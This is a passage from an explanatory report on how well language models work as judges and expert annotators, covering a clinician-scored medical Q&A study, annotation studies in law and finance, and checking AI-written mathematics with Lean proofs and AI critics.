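Williams and colleagues instead tested language models as judges using general criteria. Rwandan community health workers wrote questions, and five AI models and local clinicians answered them. Six other clinicians, general practitioners with three to five years' experience, scored about 3,000 of these answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including medical accuracy, possible harm and understanding of local conditions. They worked in pairs and discussed any scores more than a point apart. Five LLM judges then scored the answers using the same criteria and four examples of human scores.

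The researchers counted a judge as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its average score was very likely to be within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column shows how much the odds of a higher score increase when an answer is longer by one standard deviation, with 1 meaning no effect:

| Judge | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.1-Opus | 4 | 2.57 |
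| MedGemma | 3 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 1.98 |
| Clinicians | – | 1.20 |

(The paper's discussion gives GPT-5 only one.) The models were told to ignore length, but three of them favoured long answers much more than the clinicians did. GPT-5 usually gave lower scores than the clinicians, and Gemini usually gave higher ones.

The most expensive AI judge, Claude, cost about 12 cents per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. A company could have Claude rate about 76 answers for the cost of one clinician rating, but Claude would make the same kind of mistake on many of them.

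Even a model that matches the clinicians' average score can score individual answers differently. If clinicians score two answers 2 and 4, and a model scores them 4 and 2, the averages are identical. Agreement on individual answers, measured with kappa, averaged 0.22 between a model and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two models.

None of the judges matched the clinicians on demographic bias, such as bias by age or ethnicity. Almost all the models gave every answer a perfect score on this, while the clinicians saw problems in some answers. Averaging the models' scores couldn't correct this shared mistake. The best combination matched the clinicians on five criteria instead of four, but that result may be optimistic because the researchers chose the weights to fit the clinicians' scores.

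The clinicians could also be wrong. They strongly favoured answers written by people, and the models may have been right in some cases where they disagreed with the clinicians. Williams and colleagues used simple prompts without Rwandan medical guidelines, which might have helped the models. Developers have since released stronger models, but these may not recognise the bias.

Results elsewhere depend heavily on the task. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for narrow tasks, such as listing the diagnoses in a text or finding where one appeared in a list. When an experienced clinician checked the results, precision was at least 0.95 and recall at least 0.96. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but concluded that LLM judges should complement experts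 rather than replace them.

Models have also struggled to apply professional categories. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models the instructions that experts in finance, law and biomedicine had followed when labelling texts. Four models without extended reasoning matched the experts' labels 64 to 69 percent of the time on average. They matched about 84 to 87 percent of the labels when identifying clauses in contracts, but only 43 to 47 percent when identifying the purpose of a section of a legal decision. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not do significantly better in most comparisons.

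In a 2024 version of the study, *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng and colleagues described the models as 32 to 43 percent behind human experts. This overstates the difference because it counts the experts' original labels as 100 percent correct, when a new expert labelling the same texts would also disagree with some of them.

The 2025 study also had three models discuss their labels for up to two rounds. Accuracy rose and agreement became almost perfect, but the group still missed many correct labels that one model had proposed at the start. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its labels, whether they were right or wrong, while the other two models sometimes gave up correct ones.

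### Answers that few experts can check

On some questions, hiring a specialist may not be enough. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) accompanied the release of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of the company's models, many of them with Lean proofs. If checking each manuscript took a specialist 20 hours, checking them all would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Only a few people may know a given subfield well enough to check the manuscripts in it, and they also have their own work to do.

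A Lean proof removes most of this work. Anyone with the right software can run it, so a mathematician can concentrate on whether the definitions and final statement match the manuscript's claims. That still takes expertise, because a small change in a definition can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. But there is usually much less to check, because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

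In the manuscripts without Lean proofs, an AI critic could point to a suspicious step, and a debate between AIs could narrow the dispute to one lemma (a smaller result used in the proof). A specialist could then spend an hour on that lemma instead of 20 on the manuscript, although the AIs might have overlooked the real mistake. A generalist would have trouble even following the dispute. OpenAI wrote about CriticGPT in 2024 that some answers may be too complex for even an expert with AI help to evaluate correctly.
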